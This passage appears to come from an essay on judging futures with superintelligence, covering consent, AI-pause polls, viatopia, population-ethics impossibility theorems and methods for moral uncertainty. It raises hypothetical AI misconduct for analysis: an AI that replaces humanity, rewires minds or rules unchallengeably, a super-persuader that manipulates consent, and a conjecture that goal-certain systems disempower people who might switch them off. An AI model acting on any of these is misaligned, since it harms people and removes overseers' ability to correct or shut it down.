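| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; the ability to act quickly; the ability to adapt laws and norms |

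Even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear a share of the risk from superintelligence. The case for universal benefit is that fairness therefore requires giving her a share of the benefits if it goes well. She can be compensated only in the futures where she survives.

It is hard to say how large her share should be. If developers paid each person the least that person would accept for bearing the risk, she would get far less than a Californian, because poor people accept smaller sums. Equal shares would avoid this. But even generous compensation is different from consent. A government may sometimes take a person's land and pay for it, but hardly anyone thinks it may take a kidney on those terms.

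Bostrom and colleagues also give people a selfish reason to agree to share the gains from superintelligence. When nobody knows who will build it, such an agreement works like insurance. The same applies to power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2016 because people can see which companies and countries are ahead.

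Sharing could take only a small part of a very large economy's output. The paper describes a hypothetical economy in which 5% of output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. That economy would have to be 50 to 75 times the size of the world's in 2017, which is about six doublings.

The paper discusses consent as a widely held principle that advanced AI could undermine, but doesn't include it in its list of twelve goals. The goals for process mostly concern making good decisions quickly, so a small group of wise and decisive experts who shared the gains could do well on the list without asking anyone's permission.

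### Conditions for lifting a ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, about one for every 110,000 people alive, so the signatures alone show little about what the public thinks.

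Someone who cares only about welfare could accept the statement's requirement for scientific consensus and drop its requirement for public support, unless public support made success more likely. Someone who thinks people have a right to decide would require both, because people can't give informed consent to a risk that scientists don't understand. The statement doesn't define "broad" or "strong", or specify which public has to agree, and a referendum in the United States wouldn't give people in other countries a say.

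### What the public wants

Several surveys have asked about pausing or restricting advanced AI. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) and a Future of Life Institute survey asked Americans about a pause. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that the polling company Public First surveyed the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for Politico.

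| Survey | Who answered | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | Just under two-thirds for |
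| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Public First, in Irtafax | Over 2,000 people in each of six countries, September 2026 | Pausing development to reduce risks or continuing it for the benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |

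The wording of survey questions matters. Verasight's question attributed the proposed pause to "some experts" and didn't mention any downside. Support for a pause was lower when Public First set the risks against the benefits, although the two surveys also differed in other ways. Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's results, voters prefer a ban to no regulation, but they prefer safety standards to either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

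*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Voters could oppose what companies are doing now but accept superintelligence later under other conditions. Transformer reports that 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed.

Attitudes to AI in general are a poor guide to whether people consent to superintelligence. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries in a Gallup poll. People can enjoy using a chatbot and still object to a company building something that might kill them.

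The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans whether creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits, which is close to the question a deontologist would ask. Almost half (49.5%) disagreed that it would be wrong. Only 35.6% agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI. Many people apparently think that building AI is neither forbidden nor a duty, so its acceptability could depend on how developers go about it.

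On this evidence, superintelligence doesn't have strong public support in the United States or the other five countries Public First surveyed, but support for stopping isn't overwhelming either. If a decision required two-thirds of the vote, neither pausing nor continuing would win in any of the six countries, so whichever was the default would stand. The Statement on Superintelligence makes a ban the default, whereas companies can now continue unless a government stops them.

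### Aiming for a good position

A society could also postpone choosing a final destination. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The essay compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who don't know where they should end up but can still climb to higher ground and look around.

Forethought contrasts the viatopian approach with two others. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, although past utopias, starting with Plato's *Republic*, now often look dystopian. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which doesn't help them much to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer. Viatopians seek things that would be useful whatever people eventually want, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, peace and a very low risk of catastrophe.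 They would also keep many futures possible, help people accept better arguments over time, and make these arrangements hard to overturn.

Viatopia is easier to recognise from this list than from its definition, because checking whether a society is on track for a near-best future requires knowing a good deal about that future. A benevolent dictatorship might even meet the definition if it happened to be leading society toward such a future. MacAskill's earlier sketch makes this less likely, because it adds that many moral views can flourish and that people make major decisions through thoughtful, reflective processes. Neither version explicitly requires anyone's consent to the risks of reaching viatopia.

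The AI company Anthropic has a narrower goal. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, says the company's mission is to ensure "that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Anthropic thinks humanity can get some things wrong but must "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". It therefore wants Claude, for now, to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical principles, though it says this doesn't mean blind obedience. Training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values without anyone realising, and people need to be able to correct them.

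This kind of oversight preserves people's ability to change course, which is also part of viatopia, but it doesn't settle whether the public agreed to the course in the first place. Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers potentially very dangerous "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused companies should be among the leaders. Even if this is the best available bet, the people whose lives are at stake haven't agreed to it. The premise that AI is coming regardless also depends partly on what companies such as Anthropic do. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 for deliberately pacing development through outside evaluators and coordination between companies and countries.

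### Nobody can ask everyone

Unanimous consent is out of reach. Even if each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about one in 3,000. Infants can't give or refuse consent. Requiring unanimity would also let one person deny everyone else a cure for ageing.

Any workable process imposes the choice of the majority, or of its representatives, on people who disagree. Democracies do this routinely, but most also protect some rights from majority votes. Someone who thinks the right not to be killed is one of these will object to a dangerous launch of a superintelligence even if 90% of voters approve it.

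People who die while others deliberate also have a claim. At present death rates, about 62 million people would die during a year of deliberation, and they may not have agreed to wait. Many deontologists would reply that failing to save people is less serious than killing them. An 80-year-old may risk her own life on an experimental drug, but she can't gamble on superintelligence without exposing everyone else to the same risk.

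Contractualists could compare the objection to launching now with the objection to waiting. Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk of extinction and that five years of research would cut it to 5%. If death rates stayed the same, an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year would have an 80% chance of surviving a launch today but only a 70% chance of living through both the wait and the later launch. For a healthy 20-year-old, the chances would be 80% and about 95%. Waiting lowers the older person's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, while launching today lowers the younger person's by 15. The younger person has the stronger objection on these figures, but the older one could reply that she needs help more because she will probably die soon without it.

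Future people can't vote on decisions about superintelligence. Trustees could represent them, but would have to decide whether never being born counts as a loss. Keeping options open partly substitutes for a vote, because it leaves some decisions to later generations. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that the first generation able to make its values permanent will do so before thinking them through.

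### Consent after superintelligence

Consent is less meaningful if an AI can reliably persuade people to give it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any position or deal. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the deal. The adviser's value would depend on who built and chose it, and it would offer little protection if the company seeking consent supplied it.

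This is a reason to ask the public before such systems exist. But people would then be judging a technology nobody has seen, and one early vote could hardly authorise everything that came later.

AI could also weaken the case for voting. Bostrom and colleagues give three reasons for political participation: it brings more information into decisions, makes them reflect many people's interests, and may be valuable in itself. A superintelligence might know more about the facts and people's preferences than any election could reveal, which would leave only the third reason. They wonder whether people would come to see voting as quaint, or even perverse if it made decisions worse. A defender of rights can answer that competent patients may refuse treatment even when the doctor knows best.

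### When a fair process goes wrong

A process can be fair to everyone who takes part and still lead to a terrible future. For example, voters might unanimously decide to treat digital minds as property and never discover that these minds suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people could also alter their own preferences, and those of their children, until they were satisfied with a mediocre world. Everyone would then approve of a future that had lost most of its potential value.

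Rights can rule out some of these results in advance. A constitution could forbid mistreating any mind that might be able to suffer, even if voters wanted to allow it. But people would first have to agree on which rights to include, and they could leave out the most important one.

Respecting rights can also make it harder to prevent a disaster. One of the twelve goals of Bostrom and colleagues is to take drastic measures, such as intensive global surveillance, if a catastrophe is otherwise unavoidable. Many people who believe in rights would accept an exception to prevent extinction, but they would have to decide how likely extinction must be before the exception applies, and who makes that judgement. A government that wanted to watch everyone would have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

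## How the measures rank the same futures, and how to choose among them

The nine criteria are easiest to compare when we apply them all to the same futures and settle the facts in advance. Suppose these are the possibilities:

- **A. No superintelligence:** eight billion people live much as they do now, and farmers keep tens of billions of animals in misery.
- **B. Abundance under human control:** people live for about 1,400 years, consume twenty times as much as today and govern themselves. Machines that feel nothing do the work.
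- **C. Engineered contentment:** people have the same lifespans, wealth and formal powers as in B, but an AI has altered their brains so that they are always content.
- **D. Rule by a wise AI:** people live as long and as comfortably as in B, but an AI makes every important public decision and nobody can overrule it.
- **E. Replacement:** an AI painlessly kills everyone. Eight trillion digital minds take their place, all of them happier than any human has ever been.
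- **F. Hidden misery:** people live as in B, but they depend on 160 billion digital workers, 20 for each person, who suffer constantly.

Nobody farms animals in futures B to F. The table shows whether each is better or worse than A. "Depends" means people who accept the criterion could reach either verdict, and "silent" means the criterion gives no verdict.

| Criterion | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
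| Consumption and extinction risk | Better | Better | Better | Worse | Better |
| Years of life for people alive now | Better | Better | Better | Worse | Better |
| Flourishing index | Better | Better | Probably better | Silent | Better |
| What humanity would want on reflection | Better | Depends | Depends | Worse | Depends |
| People's power to pursue their goals | Better | Better | Depends | Worse | Better |
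| Fraction of the best achievable future | Better | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Total welfare, including digital minds | Better | Depends | Better | Better | Worse |
| Amount of suffering | Better | Better | Better | Better | Worse |
| Consent, rights and fair process | Silent | Depends | Depends | Worse | Worse |

B ranks above A on every criterion we can apply. We can't apply the consent criterion because the description leaves out how B came about. B could have followed a referendum or a secret launch that had a 50% chance of killing everyone.

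Futures B, C, D and F score the same on consumption and years of life. A flourishing index would probably rank C first, since its inhabitants would give themselves top marks. The power criterion doesn't penalize C either, because it measures what people could achieve if they tried, and that stays the same when they no longer want to try. The same property prevents an AI from raising the score by teaching people to want less.

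In D, the verdict on power depends on whether we measure the power of individuals or of groups. With the AI's help, each person may be able to reach more private goals than anyone can today, but people can no longer act together to change how they are governed.

E is better than A on the total view because its digital minds are so numerous and so happy. E also contains less suffering than A, and it would even if the digital minds felt nothing, because nobody would then be left to suffer.

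How the total view ranks F depends on how many workers there are. Suppose that a person's welfare is 5 in A and 10 in F, and that each worker's is −1. With 20 workers per person, F's total per person is 10 − 20 = −10, which is far worse than A. With four workers per person, the total would be 6, and the total view would rank F above A if we leave out the farm animals.

### What the criteria have in common

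Any measure that gives a score needs a zero point, a unit, a scope (whose lives it covers) and a way of combining those lives into one score. The criteria differ on all four.

| Criterion | Zero point | Unit | Scope | How it combines people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Death | Utility | Consumers | Uses an average person |
| Years of life | Death | Year or QALY | People alive now | Sum |
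| Flourishing index | Bottom of the survey scale | Point on the scale | People who answer | Weighted average |
| Reflection | None | Strength of a wish | People alive when the AI runs | Looks for agreement |
| Power | One certain outcome and no choice | Bit | Living humans | Sum that favours the least powerful |
| Best achievable future | Extinction | Share of the best | Left to the chosen theory | Left to the chosen theory |
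| Total welfare | A life neither worth living nor not | Unit of welfare | Every being with welfare | Sum |
| Suffering | No suffering | Intensity and duration | Every being that can suffer | Usually a sum |
| Consent and rights | None | None | Everyone with rights | Considers each person's claim |

Most of the disagreement about these futures comes from differences over who counts. If only humans counted, F would get the same verdicts as B on every criterion. E would be worse than A on every criterion except suffering and the index, which would still give no verdict. Disputes about what makes a life go well mainly affect C and D. Agreeing on whether digital minds count would therefore remove most of the largest conflicts, which agreeing on a theory of welfare would leave in place.

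The table also shows why nobody can simply average the nine verdicts. Reflection is a procedure and the best achievable future is a scale, and both need a theory of value to produce a verdict. If someone used the total view for either one, the average would count that view twice.

### Four principles that can't all be true

One might hope to find a single ranking that respects everything people care about. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems showing that this is impossible when populations can differ in size. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents the simplest of them, which we can illustrate with four worlds:

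- World 1 has 1 million people at a welfare level of 100.
- World 2 has the same people at 101, and another 199 million at 1.
- World 3 has 200 million people at 2.
- World 4 has 200 million people at 3.

World 2 seems at least as good as World 1. It adds people whose lives are worth living, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* finds it reasonable to hold that adding such lives can't make an outcome worse. Everyone in World 1 is also better off in World 2.

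World 3 seems at least as good as World 2, because it has a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality. The encyclopedia article *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) points out that it is hard to deny that such a world is better. World 4 is clearly better than World 3, because it has the same number of people and all of them are better off.

Most people also think that quality of life matters enough that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, with lives barely worth living. Suppose World 1 is such a population. (If a million people are too few, the argument works with larger numbers.) Then World 1 is at least as good as World 4. But World 4 is better than World 3, which is at least as good as World 2, which is at least as good as World 1. This makes World 4 better than World 1, which is a contradiction.

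So at least one of the four principles is false. Each of the usual rules for combining welfare gives one up:

| Rule | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, in millions | 100 | 300 | 400 | 600 | The priority of quality |
| Prioritarian (square root), in millions | 10 | 209 | 283 | 346 | The priority of quality |
| Average | 100 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | That World 2 is no worse than World 1 |
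| Critical level of 5, in millions | 95 | −700 | −600 | −400 | That World 2 is no worse than World 1 |

The choice of measure would greatly affect what a powerful AI did. Growiec and Prettner note that an AI maximising total welfare would aim for the largest possible population with lives barely worth living, while one maximising average welfare would keep the population small, by anything from birth control to killing.

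Compromises between the two have their own problems. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, examines a variable-value theory by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. If one person exists at a welfare level of 100, adding two people at 1 gives a score of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94. The theory therefore ranks creating someone whose life is not worth living above creating two people whose lives are. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) shows how to avoid both this result and the repugnant conclusion, but also shows that the impossibility returns if the two requirements are made slightly stronger.

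Accepting the repugnant conclusion does not remove the conflict between principles. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, replaces the principle about quality with a weaker one that rules out what he calls the very repugnant conclusion. On the total view, a world with a million people at 100 is worse than one with a million people in agony at −100 and 201 million at 1, because the totals are 100 million and 101 million. Many people who could accept a huge population of drab lives would reject the agony. But even the weaker principle conflicts with four others that seem hard to deny.

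Some philosophers respond by denying that "better than" is transitive, so World 4 can be better than World 3, and so on in a circle, without contradiction. Arrhenius answers that he can restate the theorems in terms of what we ought to choose, and they then lead to a situation where every available action is wrong. His 2011 theorem holds even if we know everything about everyone's welfare, so a superintelligence that could measure happiness perfectly would face the same conflict.

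### Whether the theorems matter in practice

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers and economists agree that a theory need not avoid the repugnant conclusion to be adequate, but for different reasons. Some distrust intuitions about very large numbers, or suspect that people who try to picture a life "barely worth living" picture a bad one instead. Others point out that rival theories may imply the same choice in every case anyone will actually face. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears raise the same possibility for climate policy in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*

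That is a good reason not to wait for a perfect theory before cutting emissions. It is less reassuring here, because a society that can copy digital minds could choose between something like World 1 and something like World 4. Agreement helps with the choice between A and B if B is available, but nobody can choose B for certain. A launch might have a 90% chance of leading to B and a 10% chance of leading to E. Someone counting years of life would accept the gamble because B is so likely, a total utilitarian might accept it partly in the hope of E, and a defender of rights might reject it.

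Knutsson denies that the theorems leave population ethics without a satisfactory theory. He observes that people who want such a theory usually assume that happiness can make up for the suffering of others, an assumption he doesn't share. His position resolves the conflict for anyone who agrees with him, but they must then accept the conclusions about extinction that most people reject. Turning from welfare to rights may not avoid the conflict either, since Cato, Harada and Oshitani have proved two impossibility results with deontologists in mind.

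### Giving an AI an uncertain objective

Eckersley, who worked at the non-profit Partnership on AI, concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have an objective that ranks every outcome. Learning the objective from people doesn't solve the problem, because supervisors whom the AI asks to compare the four worlds two at a time may well approve all four steps, and the AI still has to break one of the principles.

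His alternative is to build uncertainty into the objective. One way is to let the system leave some comparisons between outcomes undecided. At least two must stay open, because if only one does, the other three determine its answer. For example, the system could rank World 4 above World 3, and World 3 at least as high as World 2, but leave World 1 unranked against all of them.

The other way is to assign a probability to each comparison. Since the four principles can't all be true, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 100%. The AI therefore can't consistently be 99% sure of each principle, and must give at least one of them a 25% or greater chance of being false. With *n* steps in the circle, that minimum is 1/*n*.

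When a system is uncertain which option is best, Eckersley suggests that it could take the one most likely to be best if that option leads by a sufficient margin, and otherwise ask for human supervision. This could work well for a hospital allocating scarce treatment. But the supervisors have no consistent ranking either, and a superintelligence might face millions of such decisions before anyone could answer.

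He also conjectures that powerful systems that are certain of their open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower everyone else, while systems that are uncertain of their objectives won't, unless others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He hasn't proved either claim. The exception could be large, since people who might switch a system off threaten almost any objective it could have.

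### Averaging across theories

People who are unsure which ethical theory is right face the same problem as the AI. The best-known proposal is that they choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how good it is according to a given theory. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average of its scores across the theories, weighted by the person's credence in each theory, which is how likely they think it is to be right.

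Suppose someone has to choose between B and E. They have 80% credence in a theory that counts only people alive now and 20% in the total view. They first put both theories' scores on a scale from 0 to 100, then multiply the total view's scores by 100.

| | Credence | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 80% | 100 | 0 |
| Total view | 20% | 1 | 100 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | | **80.2** | **20** |
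| Total view, scores multiplied by 100 | 20% | 100 | 10,000 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness after rescaling** | | **100** | **2,000** |

The change turns an easy win for B into an easy win for E, even though the total view itself stays the same, as a temperature does when we convert it from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Under that view, E is still a hundred times as good as B. Multiplying the view's scores by anything more than about four is enough to make E win.

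Both scales can be defended. The first treats the two theories as having equal stakes. The second gives B the same value under both theories, which seems natural if they agree about how much a happy human life is worth. But on the second scale, the total view determines the choice whenever someone gives it more than 1% credence, so even someone who is almost sure it is false should let an AI replace humanity.

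Moorhouse and MacAskill find equally large reversals when they compare their cautious and ambitious options, the first a likely common-sense utopia and the second a gamble on a eutopia. They divide their credence equally between three views, on which value has no bounds, an upper bound only, or both an upper and a lower bound. The result depends on how they put the views on a common scale:

- **Equal distance from extinction to the best future.** The cautious option is much better, and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction.
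- **Equal variance.** This method gives each view's scores the same spread across a fixed range of possible outcomes. The options come out almost level, with the cautious one slightly ahead.
- **Comparison in pairs.** The unbounded view and the view with only an upper bound seem to agree about how bad suffering is, while the two bounded views seem to agree about how good happiness is. Linking the three views in this way makes the ambitious option far better.

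Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first method because it depends on the size of the universe. After the astronomical discoveries of the 1920s, someone using it would have had to cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth, even in decisions about a single town. The other two methods avoid this problem, and both give the unbounded view more influence over choices between good futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't insist on this conclusion. One counterargument they mention is that, by the standards of an unbounded view, it might be better to save that view's influence for possible worlds where far more value is achievable.

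Averaging also defeats Eckersley's aim. Once someone has fixed the credences and the scales, averaging gives every outcome a single score, and the impossibility theorems apply to that score too.

### A parliament of theories

Bostrom proposed a moral parliament, which replaces the average with negotiation. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. In the example, the view that counts only people alive now would have 80 of the 100 seats and the total view 20. B would beat E by 80 to 20 in a straight vote, whatever scale anyone used.

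Under simple majority voting, a theory with 51 seats would win every vote and the others would have no influence. Bargaining gives them some. Suppose that, if talks fail, a lottery picks B with 80% probability and E with 20%. On the original scales, the lottery is worth 80 to the larger group and 20.8 to the smaller one. A deal in which people live as in B and happy digital minds settle other star systems might be worth 99 to the larger group and 95 to the smaller one. Both would accept the deal because each values it more than the lottery, which can be established without comparing their units.

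When there are several such deals, for example if another is worth 90 to the larger group and 99 to the smaller, the delegates need a rule for dividing the gains. Eckersley objects that a parliament still contains a version of the exchange-rate problem and doesn't escape the impossibility results. Some bargaining rules ignore the units, but different rules favour different deals, so somebody has to choose the rule instead of the exchange rate. The result also depends on what happens if talks fail, and the lottery is the same fallback that Yudkowsky abandoned because it rewards threats.

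The parliament is still better than an average for someone who doesn't trust any common scale, because a theory can't dominate the result just by assigning higher stakes. But it is less precise, since two people with identical credences may predict different deals. It is also somewhat less sensitive to stakes, which is a drawback if far more really is at stake under one theory.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a stricter method, in which a machine can rank moral theories by priority. In its main example, the best plan is to steal insulin under utilitarianism and to wait under an absolute moral rule. If the absolute rule has priority, the machine waits. This requires no exchange rate between theories, but the second theory matters only when the first rates the plans equally. Theories of equal rank need some other method.

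### Minimum levels

One could also track several indicators and set a minimum level for each, instead of combining theories. For the six futures, the minimums might be that humanity survives, nobody alters people's minds without their consent, people can overrule any AI that governs them, and nobody creates a large population of suffering digital minds. A and B pass, C passes only if people agreed to the alteration and could still choose otherwise, and D, E and F fail. Utilitarians, defenders of rights and people who care mostly about their own families could all support such a list for different reasons.

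*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) develops a formal version. It derives AI training methods that maximise total welfare within limits on the harm to any person or group, and tests them on people's real preferences about matters such as allocating kidneys and distributing donated food. The methods assume that each person's welfare can be written as a weighted sum of fixed features. That may be reasonable for allocating kidneys, but the right features are much harder to list for an entire civilisation.

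The main drawback of minimum levels is that a slight difference can decide whether an option passes or fails. No launch of a superintelligence can guarantee human survival, so the first minimum has to become a limit on risk. If the limit is 1%, the rule rejects a launch that would cure every disease but carries a 1.1% risk, and allows one that would improve people's lives only slightly but carries a 0.9% risk. The rule also provides no way to choose if every option fails. A requirement to end all large-scale misery, for example, would rule out even the present world. And if several options pass, people still need some way to rank them.

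An advantage of minimum levels is that they require less agreement than a complete ranking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that building one AI to optimise humanity's combined preferences is politically infeasible, because it would go against the interests of every developer with a realistic chance of doing it. Developers might more readily accept a short list of prohibitions, since they would otherwise be free to pursue their own aims.

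### Preparing for the worst

Worst-case rules rank options by how badly they could turn out. The strictest, maximin, ranks them only by their worst possible result. Arrhenius points out that maximin, when applied to populations, implies that a single life with welfare slightly below zero outweighs any number of excellent lives.

*Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026) uses a milder rule from finance. Expected shortfall is the average result across a chosen share of the worst cases. Suppose A is worth 40 for certain, while a launch has an 89% chance of B, worth 100, a 10% chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 1% chance of a terrible future, worth −500. The launch has an expected value of 84, but its average over the worst 5% of cases is −100, so the rule ranks A higher. Over the worst half of cases, the average is 68, and the rule ranks the launch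 higher. The ranking switches at a share of about 27%, a figure that no ethical theory specifies.

Such rules give up large and likely gains to avoid unlikely disasters. That may be right when one group risks everyone's lives. But the calculation favors A too much by treating its outcome as certain, when a world without superintelligence could still suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If A had even a tiny chance of a future worth −500, maximin would rank the two options as equal. Applying a worst-case rule across theories also brings back the scaling problem, because we must decide whether the worst result under one theory is worse than the worst under another.

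### Postponing what can't be undone

The futures also differ in how easily people could leave them. People in B could later choose contentment, hand power to an AI or create happy digital minds. In C they could return to B but would never want to, and in D they could return only if the AI let them. Nobody could bring humanity back from E. People could free the workers in F, but the suffering would already have happened.

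This favours starting with B even for someone who thinks C or E may be better. Even on the total view, the delay itself loses little value. The bigger danger on that view is that people in B become comfortable and never create the digital minds. Someone must also stop impatient groups from making permanent choices during the delay, and whoever has that power may be reluctant to give it up.

It is much less useful for deciding when to leave A. A failed launch is irreversible for everyone, but the deaths that happen during the wait are irreversible too. Someone who wants to keep options open therefore still has to decide how to weigh those deaths against a lower risk of extinction.
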